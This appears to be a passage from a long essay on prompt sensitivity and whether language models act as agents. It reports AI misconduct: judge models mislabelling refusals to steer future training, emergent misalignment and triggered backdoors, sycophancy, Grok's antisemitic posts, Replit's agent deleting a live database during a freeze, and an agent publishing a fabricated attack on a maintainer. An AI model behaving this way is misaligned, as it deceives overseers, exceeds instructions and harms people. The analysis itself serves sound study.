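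Open-ended tasks may be more sensitive to wording. *AlienBench* (2026) scores how far a model's inventions depart from the familiar. With ten responses to each wording, one model averaged 5.16 on the original prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 on five rewordings. The rewordings avoided explicit cues for strangeness, such as "extraterrestrial", but one used "alien world", which might still encourage it.

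### Why a synonym can matter

Liu and Chu (2026) offer an explanation in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*. A model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers and transforms that list through a series of stages, called layers, before assigning probabilities to possible next tokens. We can think of each list as a point in space, so two differently worded prompts with the same meaning give two points.

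How much the next token's probability changes depends on how far apart the points are and how steeply the probability changes between them. Liu and Chu use a Taylor expansion, which approximates a complicated function near a point by a straight line. For points that are close enough, it gives

change in log probability ≤ steepness × distance

If the steepness is 0.01 and the distance is 70, the logarithm of a token's probability can change by up to 0.7, which is enough to double the probability from 0.4 to 0.8 or halve it to 0.2.

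In an image classifier that Liu and Chu trained, pictures of the same kind of thing moved closer together through much of the network. In language models, prompts with the same meaning moved further apart. In the 3-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2, the distance between them grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The steepness fell too little to compensate, so the limit on the change rose. Prompt sensitivity fell when Liu and Chu forced the two points together at one layer, which suggests that the distance partly causes it. Typing errors moved the points further apart than synonyms did, probably because an error breaks a word into different tokens.

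The formula gives only an upper limit on the change, and points 70 apart may be too far apart for its straight-line approximation to work. Liu and Chu tested only models with at most 4 billion weights. They also looked only at the next token, which can mislead in the same way as rigid marking. A prompt that makes a model begin with "The answer is B" instead of "B" changes the next token a great deal without changing the answer.

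### The same prompt twice

Run-to-run variation has different causes, mainly the random choice of tokens. Setting the temperature to zero removes that choice, but some variation usually remains.

Part of the reason is that computers round their results, so the order of a calculation can affect the last digit. Many programming languages give 0.6000000000000001 for (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.6 for 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). The chips that run language models do many additions at once, in an order that can vary, and a provider may send the same prompt to different kinds of machine. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can determine which one the model picks. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) points out that one changed token early in a long output can change everything after it.

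Some apparent randomness comes from a change in the context. A system prompt may include the current date, so a user who repeats a question the next day unknowingly sends the model a different input. *Dating the Model* (2026) reports identical outputs when that date was kept fixed.

Even programmers who use models directly are losing control over the randomness of the output. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) cites Google's documentation, which states that Gemini models from 3.6 Flash onwards ignore the temperature setting, which controls this randomness. Claude Opus 4.8 rejects the setting when programmers use the model through Amazon's cloud service.

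Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, compared the effects of repeating and rewording prompts on two small models. With the same prompt repeated at temperature zero, the number of distinct texts was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini, or about seven in thirty, and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Small changes of wording raised these figures to 57% and 27%. At a temperature of 0.7, however, almost every run produced a new text even when the prompt stayed the same.

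These figures count any difference in wording, even when both answers are right. But *PromptResponse* (2026) describes an experiment by Atil and colleagues in which the accuracy of five models also varied, by up to 15% between runs whose settings should have made them identical.

Leading models still vary a great deal on open-ended work. In October 2026, Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, reported tests of eight of them on 100 records of customer feedback. They asked each model three questions, such as the top five reasons why customers give feedback, and requested ten runs of each. To compare two runs, they counted the themes in each list (K₁ and K₂) and the number that matched (M), and calculated

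theme churn = 1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂)

If two lists of five themes have two in common, the churn is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest average churn, at 0.616. Among the models with enough valid answers, GPT-5.6 Sol was next, at 0.706. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest, at 0.877, which means two of its five-theme lists would share fewer than one theme on average.

The numbers depend on how similar two names must be to count as the same theme. In a repeat of the test with Claude Fable 5, a looser standard gave 0.36 and a stricter one gave 0.81. Complaints can reasonably be sorted into five groups in many ways, so a high figure doesn't mean that the answers are wrong. It would still be a problem for a manager who compares the lists from month to month and mistakes the differences for changes in what customers want.

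A deployer can prevent much of this variation. Bagal and colleagues also tested a commercial system that had sorted the records into a stored set of themes before anyone asked a question. With Claude Opus 4.8 and 1,000 records, the churn was 0.10, compared with 0.77 when the model regrouped the records each time. If the stored themes were badly chosen, though, the system would repeat the same mistake every month.

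### Separating wording from chance

Suppose a user asks a model for the last date to cancel a contract, trying four wordings that mean the same thing and running each one ten times. If we score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the scores for a wording with success rate p have variance p(1 − p).

| Wording | Success rate | Variance within the wording | Squared distance from the average rate |
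|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.0225 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.0025 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.0025 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.165 | 0.0225 |

The total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Differences between the wordings account for 0.0225 of this, or 12%. The remaining 0.165, or 88%, is variation among answers to the same wording, which the user's choice of wording doesn't explain.

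Even the 12% is probably too high. If all four wordings had a true success rate of 0.75, chance alone would make their results differ over ten runs each, and the part we attribute to wording would average about 0.014. Differences as large as those in the table would turn up roughly one time in five. With a single run per wording, we couldn't separate the effect of wording from chance at all. *Brittlebench* (2026) uses one run for each version of a question, and so treats its figure for the effect of wording as an upper limit. The variants also have to ask for the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires them to keep the task, content and answer format constant, which would rule out Riasat's pair of prompts.

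In real data, how much of the variance each source explains depends heavily on what is measured. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase and Gonnermann-Müller (2026) found that the prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in the originality of outputs, the choice of model for 41%, and variation within a model for 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for only 4%, the choice of model for 51%, and variation within a model for 34%.

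Wording can matter to an individual user even when it explains only a small share of the variance. If the rates in the contract example are real, a user who switches from wording C to wording A will fail one time in ten instead of one time in two. But the user could learn this only by doing the forty runs and already knowing the right date, and someone with one contract to check usually sees one answer. The user could also run wording C three times, and independent runs would include at least one right answer 87.5% of the time. That helps if the user can recognise the right answer, though reading the cancellation clause in the contract might be quicker.

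The user had no control over the random draws, the machine that ran the model, a date in the system prompt or the model's sensitivity to synonyms. Developers can reduce this sensitivity. Sadrieh found that training on several phrasings of the same task, combined in a way that reduced conflicts between them, nearly halved the variance on individual examples in some models, with little loss of accuracy.

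## Whether changing with the prompt counts against being an agent

Prompt sensitivity makes it harder to blame users, but people who deny that models are agents can also use it as evidence. They argue that an agent has fairly stable goals and beliefs, while a model's apparent goals and beliefs change with its prompt, so the model has none of its own and is not an agent. If this argument works, it supplies the premise that the argument from prompts needs to infer a lack of agency from dependence.

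### The instability argument

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, give the argument in its fullest form and apply it to AI agents as well as chatbots. Before we can say that something plans or pursues a goal, they argue, we have to be able to pick it out and recognise it again later. They set four conditions for this:

- **Identifiability:** observers can tell the agent apart from its surroundings.
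- **Continuity:** it remains the same agent during a session.
- **Persistence:** it remains the same agent from one session to the next.
- **Consistency:** its actions and descriptions don't contradict one another.

They think four features of language models undermine these conditions. A model keeps no record of earlier exchanges, its outputs vary from run to run, small changes in wording can have large effects, and everything it receives about the world comes as text that someone could have written differently.

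Suppose a company's AI agent promises a supplier on Monday to pay within 30 days. On Tuesday the wrapper restarts the model with a summary of Monday's talks that leaves out the promise, and the model insists on 60 days. On Perrier and Bennett's view, there may be no good way to decide whether one agent broke its promise or a second agent never made one. They argue that adding a memory doesn't solve the problem, because a memory is only more context, which the model can still contradict.

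They conclude that AI agents are not "normal" agents and that researchers should measure how coherent each one is. This conclusion is weaker than the tool view because they accept that agency can come in degrees and that the importance of the instability is largely an empirical question.

They also consider the objection that people and companies change too. They reply that a person persists however others describe them, and a company persists because of stable legal practices, but an AI agent has nothing comparable to make it persist. This is a good reason to doubt that Monday's AI agent is the same one as Tuesday's, but a weaker reason to doubt that either had a goal. Someone with severe amnesia may forget a promise within minutes and still be an agent while making tea. There might have been two short-lived agents, one on each day, which is close to Chalmers's view that we talk to something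 tied to one conversation.

### Which changes matter

Every agent's conduct depends on what it perceives, so the argument can't require an agent to behave the same way everywhere. Perrier and Bennett accept this and say that something that never changed would not be an agent. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) offers a better standard by defining a persona as the set of characteristics that persist across one speaker's texts. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still have one persona, because their values and the situation together predict what they write.

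By this standard, many effects of a prompt do not count against a model being an agent. If an AI agent that manages a charity's budget reads that a grant has fallen through and cuts spending, it has changed its behaviour because it is still pursuing the same goal.

New instructions are a harder case. A barrister may argue for a landlord one week and a tenant the next, and we still think the barrister has goals. But the barrister has some aims that no client supplied, such as keeping a good reputation, and these limit what the barrister will do for either side. A defender of the tool view can say that a model has only the aims in its latest instructions. To answer this, we would need to find an aim that stays the same when the instructions change.

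Changes in presentation count most clearly against having a goal. If a model prefers a larger reward next year to a smaller one today, but reverses this when the same options appear in the opposite order, the goal of getting more money can't explain both choices. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports tests of this kind on 30 models. When only the labels of the options changed, most models were almost perfectly stable at some time horizons, though several were less stable at others. Across eight versions of the scenario, some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points, while others barely moved. But one version hinted at what to choose by emphasising long-term thinking, and a model that followed this hint was not being erratic.

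### The disease problem

People's choices also depend on how the options are described. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose the certain option. A second group chose between the same options described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

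"The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice" (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) describes an experiment in which two groups chose between programs to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read how many people would be saved and the other read how many would die, and their choices differed. The groups had the same options, because if 200 of 600 people live, 400 die. Yet we don't usually take the result to show that people aren't agents.

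*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports an even larger shift in models. In the study, 82 models answered a voting problem in which an individual's interest conflicted with the group's. Each model answered 20 times for each of two logically equivalent descriptions of the problem. The models chose option B in 4.3% of responses to one description and 68.8% of responses to the other, a gap of 64.5 points, compared with 50 for Tversky and Kahneman's participants. The problems are too different for this to show that models are easier to sway than people, and the size of the effect varied a lot between model families.

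The comparison with people covers only some of the ways a model's choices change with the prompt. In the disease problem, the gamble saves 200 people on average (⅓ × 600), the same number as the certain option, so a small change in wording may be enough to change the choice. The effect is also predictable, since people tend to avoid risks when they are thinking about gains and take them when they are thinking about losses. And both groups presumably wanted fewer deaths. If a model's close choices shift in a similarly predictable direction, that counts against its being an agent no more than it would for a person, but reversing a strong preference because someone renumbered the options counts against it more.

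### Do models have stable preferences?

The best-known evidence of stable preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They took 500 possible events, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They asked each question in both orders and combined the answers. Then they tried to give every event a score, called its utility, that would predict the choices. Because a model's answers vary, each utility has a mean μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

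P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If the fall in poverty has a mean one point higher than the kayak's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the fall in poverty about 84% of the time.

The larger the model, the better these scores predicted its choices. Larger models were also less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. Random answers would be circular for one in four sets of three options, but the largest models' answers were circular less than 1% of the time. GPT-4o's scores stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put the question after pages of unrelated software work.

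Combining the two orders hides one kind of instability, because a model that always picked the first option would look indifferent between all the options. Larger models were more decisive than smaller ones, so this habit can't explain the larger models' results. A more serious limit is that most of the questions asked what a model would prefer, without giving it anything to do. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their own highest-scoring option a little over 60% of the time.

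Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They gave GPT-4o and four other leading models of the time 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the possible answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often moved the ratings by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the standard deviation of the national average answers across 15 countries. A change of layout could therefore matter more than a typical difference between countries.

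The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things, and a model's ranking of items can be fairly stable while its ratings are very unstable. If reversing the answers raised every rating by 0.15, that would be a large change by Khan and colleagues' measure, but the correlations that Mazeika and colleagues used would still be a perfect 1, because every item would keep its place relative to the others.

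The results conflict on how GPT-4o values human lives. When it had to choose between outcomes, its choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. When Khan and colleagues let it answer that it had no preference, it gave that answer in every comparison between 11 countries. When they removed that option, a ranking of countries reappeared. They conclude that the ranking came largely from how researchers asked the question.

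However, letting the model give a neutral answer changes the question. Parents who love two children equally may still lean one way if forced to choose, so a forced choice can make a slight lean look like a firm preference. A neutral answer isn't decisive either, since a developer could train a model to give it regardless of the model's other tendencies. A better test would have the model allocate scarce medicine as part of a longer task, without asking about nationality.

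Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, checked whether such preferences extend to new cases. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had a model write weaker and stronger versions of each, giving 100 "ladders" of seven steps. For example, if a model prefers a law that protects a forest to a new concert hall, it should also prefer a law that protects the forest better to the concert hall. They compared every step with each of 30 fixed alternatives 20 times. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a stronger version less often than a weaker one.

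Across 16 set-ups, the average pass rate was 59.5%. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, passed 80.1%. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time. They could evidently tell which step was better, but this didn't reliably carry over to other choices.

The pass rate understates the models' coherence in one way and overstates it in another. A single small dip in six steps counts as a failure, so if dips occurred independently, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean about 92% of the steps had no dip (0.917⁶ ≈ 0.595). But a model that always chose the concert hall, however good the forest law became, would pass every time. Claude Opus 4.6's choices changed notably little from step to step, which may partly explain its high score.

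Ajayi and colleagues also dispute that coherence grows with scale. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of the comparisons and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54.1%. With reasoning, they passed 58.6% and 74.3%, but GLM-4.5 fell from 79.5% to 70.7%. The subject mattered even more. Models with reasoning passed 89% of the comparisons about life and species but only 39% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce contradictions in the writing they learned from. People argue about freedom much more than about whether to save species, so a person might well show the same pattern.

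### Beliefs that survive rewording

The evidence for stable beliefs is better. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) note that people's beliefs are inconsistent too, and ask whether a model's answers are consistent enough for one belief to predict them. They used 500 cases from each of three areas: kidney disease screening, the results of social science experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy. For each case they gave the model 16 prompts, some asking how likely something was and others asking for a decision that depended on it.

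They then looked for a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, that would account for all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision they assumed that

logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z)

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and β is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. With the most capable models, a belief inferred from some of the answers put the others in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models did much worse.

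Some of the prompts described the same decision in different ways. In one, the model was supposed to act if the probability of an event was above a third. In another, missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm. Another offered a bet that gained two points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. If z is the probability of the event, the expected gain from the bet is 2z − (1 − z) = 3z − 1, which is positive when z is above a third. Anyone who cares only about the average result should therefore decide the same way under all three prompts. Weaker models often needed a stronger belief before they would bet, as a cautious person might. In the strongest models, these differences had largely disappeared.

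This counts against Perrier and Bennett's claim that the instability is inherent in language models. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) also counts against it. The study put 20 factual questions to 29 models, with and without irrelevant cues, and collected 20 answers to each version. The leading models were highly stable, but models with extra training on a narrow task were much less stable. Some changes to that training restored stability. A prompt can also make a model steadier. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) found that models contradicted themselves less on survey questions when the context included a coherent set of labelled examples.

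None of this shows that models have stable goals. Smolin and Wilder's prompts often told the model how to weigh the possible results, and each case called for a single decision. Smolin and Wilder also found that a belief can be a feature of one conversation more than of the model. They had two models reason about the same case several times and then asked for a probability. About half the variation in the probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning the model had just produced.

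### A character that the prompt selects

A third position tries to explain both the stability and the shifts by holding that a model can play many characters and the prompt selects one. The pseudonymous writer janus set this out in *Simulators* in 2022, and Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots as role-playing in 2023. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains that this early version could be read as denying that there is any individual to find, because the model is too unlike an agent and the characters are short-lived products of role play. On this view, inferring what the model wants from what it has just written is like inferring that Shakespeare wanted King Duncan dead because Macbeth did.

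In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain where the characters come from. They gave a model that had only been pretrained the start of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it too. The model continued with David giving her a lukewarm reference. They argue that a model has to represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't know to predict text like this. When the context contains little information about a speaker, many speakers are possible, which is why *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) treats a pretrained model as a mixture of personas.

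According to Marks and colleagues, later training refines one of these characters, the helpful "Assistant", and users mostly deal with that character. Their best evidence is that a model trained to write insecure code for people who hadn't asked for it also began to express a wish to harm humans. They explain that the training led the model to play the sort of character who would slip security holes into someone's program, and a malicious character is an obvious fit. If the training prompts openly request insecure code, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, and the wider effect disappears even though the code is the same.

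*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested this more directly by training models on stories about human characters that included no examples of how the Assistant behaves. The characters' traits could still transfer to the Assistant. The patterns of internal activity that correspond to character traits also seem to form early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found them within the first 0.22% of one model's pretraining, and they could still change the model's behaviour after all its later training.

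These results fit the character view well but don't prove that a character is all there is. Perhaps training on one kind of bad behaviour just makes related kinds more likely, and "character" is a convenient name for the pattern. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is.

### Persona drift

If the Assistant is a character, a model might stop playing it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied this in three open models, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and recorded its average internal activity in each. They then defined a direction:

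Assistant Axis = average activity as the Assistant − average activity in the other roles

This direction was close to the main way the roles differed. Consultants and reviewers were near the Assistant's end, and bards and ghosts were near the other. When the researchers artificially pushed a model's activity away from the Assistant, the model became more likely to claim another identity, and pushing further often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

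Ordinary conversations could also move a model along the axis. Coding and how-to questions kept it close to the Assistant, while emotional disclosures and pressure to reflect on how it works moved it away. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activity within its normal range reduced harmful replies without making the models less capable. Lu and colleagues conclude that later training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant.

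Drift is better evidence for the instability argument than a reversed answer scale, because it affected what the model seemed to be trying to do, and nobody had instructed the model to change. But the drift had recognisable causes and followed a direction that researchers could measure and limit.

### Who would the agent be?

On the character view, the agent is the Assistant, so a prompt that makes the model talk like a pirate replaces the Assistant with another character rather than changing the Assistant's goals. We should expect goals to be stable within a character but not across characters, because the same weights can support many characters with different goals.

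A sceptic will object that this makes the theory impossible to refute, since we could explain any contradiction by inventing another character. The objection is fair unless the characters are few and steady enough for us to predict what the model will do next. Beckmann and Butlin report that the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman similarly want entities with fairly simple and coherent beliefs and desires, and don't want to divide the system too finely.

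Beckmann and Butlin think there are three good candidates for a mind, if there is one: the model as it runs in one conversation, a character within one conversation, and a character that recurs across many. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that the lasting partner we seem to be talking to is an illusion, because only the transcript and the weights carry over from one token to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also draws on its internal results for every earlier token. When Llama 3 70B predicts the 101st token, it has 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to the previous hundred. Birch could answer that these add nothing because a program can recalculate them all from the transcript and the weights. This dispute may not matter much for goals, since a company can keep its plans entirely in documents.

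The model that produces the character may also be an agent. Marks and colleagues describe one picture in which the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. In a second picture, the model has its own goals and plays the Assistant only because that serves them. The model itself would be an agent only on the second picture.

A model can do real harm while playing a character, though calling it a character can also make it sound harmless. A model that plays a reckless trader and has access to a brokerage account really sells the shares, unlike an actor playing a poisoner, who kills nobody. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* mentions that, for a brief period, xAI's chatbot Grok sometimes identified itself as "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic comments. People read those comments, even if Grok was playing a character.

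Real effects alone don't make the character an agent. But suppose the reckless trader keeps looking for riskier investments, changes its methods when the bank blocks a transfer, and hides its losses. If agency requires only the flexible pursuit of a goal, as some accounts hold, it doesn't seem to matter that the goal began as part of a role.

### Results that would count

Tests on long tasks could do the most to strengthen the instability argument. Researchers could give an AI agent a week's work, change only the layout of its instructions or the order of its files, and see what it ends up trying to achieve. If the best models regularly ended up pursuing different results, it would be hard to say they had goals of their own, though different routes to the same result would prove little. The case for agency would be stronger if goals inferred from some tasks predicted a model's choices in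 new ones, as the beliefs inferred by Smolin and Wilder did, and if those choices changed when the reasons for them changed.

The main test of the character view is whether knowing the character tells us more than knowing the model. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) reports a partial test. Software trained on 145,090 posts and comments by AI agents identified which of 43 assigned personas had written a given post or comment 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% by chance. So models do express the characters they receive, but the software might have recognised personas by their favourite topics alone. A harder test would be to assign the same character to two models, and two opposed characters to one model, and then give them all a task in which their goals conflict. If the same aim kept appearing in one model whichever character it played, that would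 be evidence that the model has a goal of its own.

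## Outputs that nobody asked for

A model sometimes produces an output that no user asked for and no user's wording seems to explain. Critics of the tool view often treat these outputs as signs that the model has its own goal, while defenders look for a person who caused them. An experiment can at least show where an output came from, because only a few things go into it: the user's prompt, the system prompt, outside text such as web pages and emails, the weights, and chance.

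### Changing one source at a time

The test is to hold everything fixed except one source, change that source, and run the model many times. Let r(u, s, e, w) be the share of runs that contain the unexpected output when the model has the user's prompt u, the system prompt s, the outside text e and the weights w. If s′ is a different system prompt, then

effect of the system prompt = r(u, s, e, w) − r(u, s′, e, w)

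The same subtraction works for the user's prompt, the outside text and the weights. It isn't needed for chance, because if r is 0.6 with nothing changed, chance determines whether a particular user sees the output.

Suppose a hotel's chatbot often recommends the same restaurant to guests who ask only for directions to the cathedral. The hotel makes one change at a time and runs the model 100 times after each.

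| Change | Runs that mention the restaurant |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| The guest words the question differently | 58 |
| The hotel deletes a line about local partners from the system prompt | 3 |
| The model reads a different map page | 61 |
| The hotel switches to another model | 20 |

The guest's wording hardly matters, so advice on better prompting wouldn't help. Deleting the line removes 57 of the 60 mentions, and switching models removes 40. The two numbers add up to more than 60 because the output usually needs both the line and a model that responds to it this way. The test can therefore show which changes would have prevented an output, but not how much of the output is due to the line and how much to the model.

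The result also depends on what we substitute for the guest's original message. If the guest had sent nothing, the restaurant would never have come up, but the same is true of everything the chatbot produces, so we learn nothing about this output in particular. It is fairer to compare the original with another message the guest could reasonably have written.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on models that grade other models. A "judge" model read conversations in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction, such as one to help maintain a system for surveilling citizens, and had to label each conversation "compliant" or "non-compliant". The right label was always "non-compliant". One version of the prompt added that developers would use conversations labelled "non-compliant" to train future models not to behave as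 Claude had. Another version said the same about conversations labelled "compliant".

With the first version, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts. The figure fell to 16.7% when only the stated consequence was changed, and to 27.8% when no consequence was stated. The conversations were the same throughout, so the sentence about training caused the difference. The weights mattered too. With the first version, GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label in 11.1% of attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1.1%. But Lynch and colleagues chose conversations about subjects that Claude models often treat as morally important, so these figures aren't a fair ranking of the models.

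When the researchers defined "non-compliant" more strictly, Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell to 6.7% of attempts, so a defender of the tool view can point out that a better prompt helped. However, the model gave the right label in only about 18% of attempts. In the other 75.6%, it gave no properly formatted label, mostly because it declined to choose. When the researchers kept the original definition and offered a third label for declining the task, Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 26.7% of attempts.

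Nobody had asked for wrong labels, and the sentence about training described only what would happen after the judge gave its labels. The labels changed when the described effects did, and Kenton and colleagues use this kind of change to identify agents. This is fairly good evidence that a model can act for a goal that came from neither the user nor the prompt, although it may well have come from the developer's training.

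### Same prompts, different weights

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The model began to praise users' poor ideas lavishly and encourage their anger and doubts, even when they wrote much as they had the week before. OpenAI changed the system prompt two days later to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI later explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another reward that had limited flattery. Results from automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

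The update came close to being a controlled experiment, because hundreds of millions of people kept using ChatGPT much as before, and the replies changed when the weights did. The change can be explained without supposing that the model had a goal, so someone who sees the model as a tool can call the update a manufacturing defect. But they can't still claim that the output is only as good as the user, because the users hadn't changed. Users did contribute in a sense, since their ratings went into the training, but someone who clicked a thumbs-up under a kind reply wasn't asking the model to be kind about a stranger's bad business plan.

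The insecure-code experiment that Marks and colleagues discuss makes a similar comparison under controlled conditions. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the replies contained security holes but didn't mention them. They then asked it eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what to do when bored. About 20% of the answers were harmful or hostile to people, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Both models got the same questions, so the difference in their answers came from the new weights.

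In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when the prompt included a particular trigger. The resulting model rarely gave harmful answers without the trigger. A user's words could therefore strongly affect the output, but a user who typed the trigger by accident would have had no way of knowing that it had this effect.

A defender of the tool view can trace both episodes back to the developers and researchers who did the training, but those people hadn't asked for the results either. Betley and colleagues wanted a model that wrote insecure code, and its hostility towards humans surprised them.

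### Grok's changed instructions

On 14 May 2025, xAI's Grok posted replies about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa to people on X who had asked about unrelated subjects, including a baseball player's pay. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt early that morning without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company said the change broke its policies, and it began publishing Grok's system prompts so that outsiders could check them.

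This case fits the tool view better than any other here. The model followed an instruction that a person had written, and its replies can be explained without assuming it had a goal of its own. But that person wasn't the user. Someone who asked about baseball couldn't see the instruction or remove it by asking a better question.

In July, Grok began posting antisemitic remarks, including some in which it called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI tried something close to the tracing test, changing and removing instructions to find which ones were responsible. xAI blamed old instructions that a software update had restored for about 16 hours. These instructions told the bot not to worry about offending people and to match the tone and context of the post it was answering.

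With those lines in place, outside text mattered a great deal, because a hateful post could draw a hateful reply. Some users were trying to provoke Grok, so their prompts also contributed. xAI didn't publish rates, so it's hard to say how much each source mattered. But many of the remarks went well beyond what anyone had requested, unlike the sexualised images that Grok later made on users' instructions.

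### A clear instruction and a deleted database

A language model can produce a bad result even when the user's instructions are clear, though defenders of the tool view often assume that a vague prompt is to blame. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs code from a description in ordinary language. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. During the freeze, the agent ran a command that deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

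The agent then produced messages saying that it had "panicked" when a query returned no results and that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin recovered it anyway. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

Without rerunning the session, we can't tell which source mattered most. After days of work, the instruction about the freeze may have been a small part of a very long context. The empty query result may have made a repair command more likely. With a different random draw, the agent might have asked Lemkin a question instead of deleting the database. The agent's claim that it panicked doesn't settle this, because a model generates explanations of its conduct the same way it generates any other text, and people who delete databases often say they panicked.

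The deletion is weak evidence of independence, even though it was the opposite of what someone had asked for. A system that had lost track of the instruction would have behaved the same way, and it's hard to see what goal the deletion could have served. The tool view handles this well by treating the agent as a dangerous product, like a saw sold without a guard, but it can't attribute the fault to the prompt.

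The model's output did harm only because the wrapper let the model run commands on the live database. Replit's fix limited the damage such an output could do, whether or not it made such outputs less likely.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. The programmer, Scott Shambaugh, is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces his account.

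The agent, called MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model use a computer and the internet with little supervision. It had proposed a small change to make matplotlib faster. Shambaugh closed the request on 11 February because the project requires the involvement of a person who understands any new code. Of the projects compared in *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026), only matplotlib explicitly prohibited accounts like MJ Rathbun's and threatened consequences.

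Shambaugh also had a reason specific to this change. In a second post carried by the AI Incident Database, he explains that he had reserved the task to help new programmers learn. He had spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to do it.

The agent searched Shambaugh's past contributions and looked up personal information about him. It then published a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting "his little fiefdom", and presented invented details as fact. It posted a link to the post for Shambaugh with the words "Judge the code, not the coder". It also published a second post about what it had learned from the fight, and later an apology, but left the attack online. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw supported the agent. The maintainers eventually decided the change wasn't worth making, regardless of who had written it.

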